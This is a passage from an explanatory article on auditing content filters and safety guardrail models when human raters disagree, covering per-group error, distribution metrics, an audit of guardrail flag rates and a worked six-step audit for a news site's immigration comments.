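|---|---|---|
| Real toxicity model, ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Real toxicity model, share of toxic comments caught | 82.7% | 49.9% |
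| Perfect toxicity model, ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.734 |
| Perfect model of articles' credibility, accuracy | 100% | 62.6% |
| Perfect model of adult content, accuracy | 100% | 79.5% |
| Perfect model of objects in images, accuracy | 100% | 91.1% |
| Perfect model of word meanings, accuracy | 100% | 99.7% |

The real toxicity model did almost as well as a perfect predictor of the majority. Training it to match the majority more closely would gain very little, because nearly all of the remaining shortfall comes from people disagreeing with each other. A developer can use a pilot of about 1,000 texts to find the score a perfect predictor would get, before paying for a full dataset.

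The exact figures are less certain than the size of the drop. When Gordon and colleagues estimated slips by a different method, the perfect toxicity model scored 0.806 instead of 0.734. In a check on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times, the correction moved the accuracy score only 27% of the way towards the score measured against those raters' most frequent answers.

The correction also treats all raters as interchangeable. Leaving the immigration comment up matches the view of 65% of the panel but only 25% of the immigrants, and a score that pools all raters can't show that difference.

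### Errors by group and by person

A developer can show it by calculating the error separately for each group:

error for group g = answers from group g that the model gets wrong / all answers from group g

If the filter leaves the comment up, its error is 75% for immigrants, 25% for the other raters and 35% overall. The worst-group error is the highest error for any group, here 75%. Measured over a whole test set, it shows whether a filter with a low average error does poorly for some group.

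Worst-group error can also make a fair model look unfair, because error estimates from small groups vary widely by chance. Suppose a model's true error is 20% for each of ten groups, and each group supplies 25 independent answers. At least one group will have a measured error of 32% or more about two-thirds of the time. Developers should therefore publish each group's error with a confidence interval and the number of answers used to calculate it.

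Lo and colleagues also calculate a score for each person and average those scores, so that someone who rated 1,000 texts counts no more than someone who rated 20. They test models on people whose labels were not used in training, so a model gains no advantage from having learned its raters' habits.

Averaging a model's errors over people can still hide which people it predicts badly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 ways of predicting individual ratings on 46 English datasets. The predictions were worse for raters who often disagreed with others. This is partly inevitable, since a method that learns from other people's answers will do worst on people who differ from them. Errors were not significantly higher for raters who had labelled fewer texts, so a developer shouldn't assume that collecting more labels from an outvoted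 rater will solve the problem.

### Comparing whole distributions

Some models predict how a panel will split, and a developer can measure how far the prediction is from the actual split. *Manhattan distance* adds up the gaps. If a model predicts that 5% of raters will call the immigration comment harmful, and 35% do, the distance is

|0.05 − 0.35| + |0.95 − 0.65| = 0.60

The soft Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps, which is 0.18 here. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) recommends it as a complement because it is especially sensitive to overconfident predictions.

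Neither measure reflects that a rating of 4 is closer to 5 than a rating of 1 is. If every rater gives a comment 5 out of 5, a prediction of all 4s and a prediction of all 1s have the same Manhattan distance from the actual ratings. Wasserstein distance, which *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains as the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, is 1 for the 4s and 4 for the 1s.

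The distance between a model's labels and human labels is hard to interpret without a measure of how much people differ from each other. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) used total variation distance, which is half the Manhattan distance. GPT-5's labels were 0.57 from the human ones, but this should be judged against the distance of 0.45 between two halves of the human panel. Randomised model labels were 0.75 from the human ones.

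A model can also predict the right overall split while being wrong about who objects. If it expected none of the immigrants and seven of the sixteen other raters to object to the immigration comment, its distance for that comment would still be zero. Gordon and colleagues also point out that many people may dislike what the system decides even when its prediction is perfect, so a developer needs to test the decision as well as the predicted distribution.

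The Learning with Disagreements competition tests how well models predict both the split in raters' answers and each rater's own answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, which 15 teams entered. The 2023 edition covered hate speech and misogyny, but the 2025 tasks were irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another, so the results bear only indirectly on harm labels. The table shows errors in predicting individual raters' answers. For sarcasm and paraphrase, the error is the average distance between the predicted answer and the rater's actual answer, as a share of the rating scale.

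| Task | Best team | Always the most common answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |
| Sarcasm | 15.6% | 23.9% | 35.2% |
| Paraphrase | 8.0% | 36.2% | 36.7% |
| Whether a statement follows | 12.4% | 34.5% | 49.7% |

On the irony task, which had yes-or-no labels from 506 raters, only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. The large gains came on the last two tasks, where the same four people had labelled every item and the leading systems used explanations those people had written. A filter would not have such explanations for a new comment. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well the systems would work for new users.

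The overall winner gained a lot from seeing examples of each rater's past answers, as GPT-4.1 did in PluriHarms, and almost nothing from demographics.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

Most filters in use give a single verdict rather than a distribution. In June 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* compared human verdicts with those of four filters that remove text from language models' training data and three guardrail models (Llama-Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard). Two raters decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences from a public web crawl. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails had flagged.

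The two raters, a man and a woman, were undergraduate linguistics students interning with the research team. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. The researchers call this a "first-pass audit" and accept that two people can't represent how judgments of harm vary between groups.

The researchers also made disagreement more likely by deliberately including extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails had reached different verdicts. Suppose the raters would keep 95% of the disputed sentences that a guardrail flags and 40% of the other sentences it flags. If one flagged sentence in five is disputed, they would keep 51% of all flagged sentences, but in a sample with equal numbers of each kind, they would keep 67.5%. The 91.3% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often guardrails are wrong in ordinary use.

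The raters' task also differed from the guardrails'. All three guardrails flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic party of using asylum as a guise to let in "massive numbers of foreigners", but one rater worried that removing it would lose "some political points of view". That is a sensible reason to keep the sentence in training data, but it doesn't show whether an immigrant would find the same words threatening in a chatbot's reply. The 91.3% figure shows only that two people, thinking about what to remove from a body of text, rejected most of the guardrails' decisions on a deliberately contentious sample.

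The audit's comparison of flag rates doesn't depend on those two people. Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. But the comparison covered only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, and it didn't adjust for their other content. For instance, Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central America, but a blocklist of sexual terms also caught 99.3% of those sentences, so many may have been sexual material. A high flag rate is a good reason to read the sentences, but it doesn't prove the flags were wrong.

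The guardrails' labels also differed from one another. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama-Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama-Guard and Qwen3Guard. Llama-Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy, and on sentences that no filter had flagged, about two-thirds of its "unsafe" labels were for intellectual property or privacy.

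Developers often have another model judge whether a chat model's answers are safe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measured agreement between pairs of these automated judges and found kappas from 0.47 to 0.66, so a developer who chooses a judge is also choosing a standard of safety. Averaged over many answers, the judges' ratings showed broadly the same trends. The judges are therefore more reliable for comparing two chatbots than for measuring how often one of them is unsafe.

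### Estimating a group's answers on a small budget

A developer who wants the target group's view of a large test set may not be able to pay its members to rate everything. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, propose a cheaper method called Perspective-Driven Inference. A language model labels every text, people label a few, and the human answers correct the model's average. In simplified form,

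group's estimate = model's average on all texts + average of (human answer − model's answer) on the sampled texts

Suppose the model predicts that immigrants would object to 30% of a site's comments. On a sample of those comments, immigrants object 20 percentage points more often than the model predicts, so the corrected estimate is 50%.

The method also selects who provides labels. In the experiments, it collected the first 100 of 200 human labels at random and used them to estimate which groups the model misjudged most. It then sampled those groups more often. To correct for the uneven sampling, it weights each answer in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

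Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, using GPT-5.2 to generate the model labels. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the average rating in the full data.

| Method | Average over three age groups | Raters aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with a few examples | 14.2 | 24.5 |
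| GPT-5.2 playing a person with the rater's demographics | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Correction with 200 randomly chosen human labels | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Human labels made far more difference than the choice of whom to ask. Targeting the hardest group improved the estimate for that group by only 0.4 points and made the average over the three groups worse. The comparison doesn't include a method that simply averages the 200 human answers, so it is unclear how much the model's labels helped.

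Targeting helps only if the model misjudges some groups more than others. The researchers checked for this in tweets about Brexit that three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people had labelled for hate speech. The model's error did not differ significantly between the two groups, so they did not run the method on those tweets. They advise checking the first random batch for a difference before deciding whether to target anyone. Targeting also gives more of the labelling work to groups that models already serve badly, and Mehrotra and colleagues say pay should reflect this.

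The result is a group average over many texts, so it can't determine how a single comment should be labeled. It suits an audit, where a developer might want to know how often immigrants would object to the comments a filter leaves up.

### An audit in six steps

Suppose a news site tests its filter on 1,000 comments about immigration. Thirty people rate each comment, ten of them immigrants.

The site should first state whose standard its label represents. Here "harmful" means that most immigrants reading the thread would find the comment harmful. The site also needs to set its pass mark before seeing any results, or it could choose one that makes the filter look good. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences between groups without judging them against a norm. This site will pass the filter if it misses at most 20% of harmful comments and flags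 at most 5% of harmless ones.

Next, the site publishes who the raters were, how it recruited them, the exact question they answered and how it chose the comments. Readers can judge how much weight to give the 91.3% figure in the June 2026 audit only because the researchers disclosed these details. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* also recommends publishing how often a filter's word list flags content about different identity groups.

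The site then reports the results under at least two aggregation rules.

| Result | Majority of all 30 raters | Majority of the 10 immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 100 | 160 |
| Harmful comments the filter missed | 10 (10%) | 60 (37.5%) |
| Harmless comments the filter flagged | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 10 of 840 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy | 97% | 93% |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The site said its label expresses immigrants' judgment, and by that standard the filter fails. The problem barely affects accuracy because most comments are harmless under either rule. The 95% interval for the share of harmful comments missed runs from about 30% to 45% under the immigrants' rule and from 6% to 17% under the panel's, so chance in the selection of comments doesn't explain the result. These intervals don't account for errors in the labels, and where the ten immigrants split six to four, a different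 ten might have reversed the label.

The fourth step is to list the comments on which the rules disagree.

| Who called the comment harmful | Comments | Flagged by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Both majorities | 90 | 84 |
| Only the immigrants' majority | 70 | 16 |
| Only the full panel's majority | 10 | 6 |
| Neither majority | 830 | 4 |

The filter missed 60 comments that most immigrants called harmful, and the full panel's majority had called 54 of them harmless. More training on the panel's majority labels would therefore teach the filter to repeat those 54 misses. Staff can read all 80 disputed comments in an afternoon and see whether they have something in common, such as telling people to leave without using a slur. For a larger test set, the method in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* infers rules for each group, which can help find texts that one group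 called unsafe and another safe. Some of those rules differ but lead to the same verdict, so people still have to read the texts.

The site should also let people appeal, whether it removed their comment or left up one they object to. An appeal adds a complainant, which a test set usually lacks, and gives a reviewer reasons to weigh. If the reviewer changes a label, the site should also correct the labels on similar comments. Appeals can't replace the panel, because readers driven away by the comments are unlikely to file them.

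Finally, the site should relabel part of the test set regularly, perhaps once a year. The judges in *Ellison* expected their standard to change as reasonable women's views did, and a label from 2026 may not match what immigrants think in 2029. Asking some of the original raters again, alongside new ones, helps to show whether opinions have changed or only the panel has. A single rater's reversal is weak evidence of a change in opinion, because at the average slip rate that Gordon and colleagues estimated for Jigsaw, 12.2%, about 21% of repeat answers would differ even if nobody had changed their mind. But slips on an evenly divided comment roughly cancel out, so if many more raters move from "harmless" to "harmful" than the other way, the site should update the label and test the filter again.
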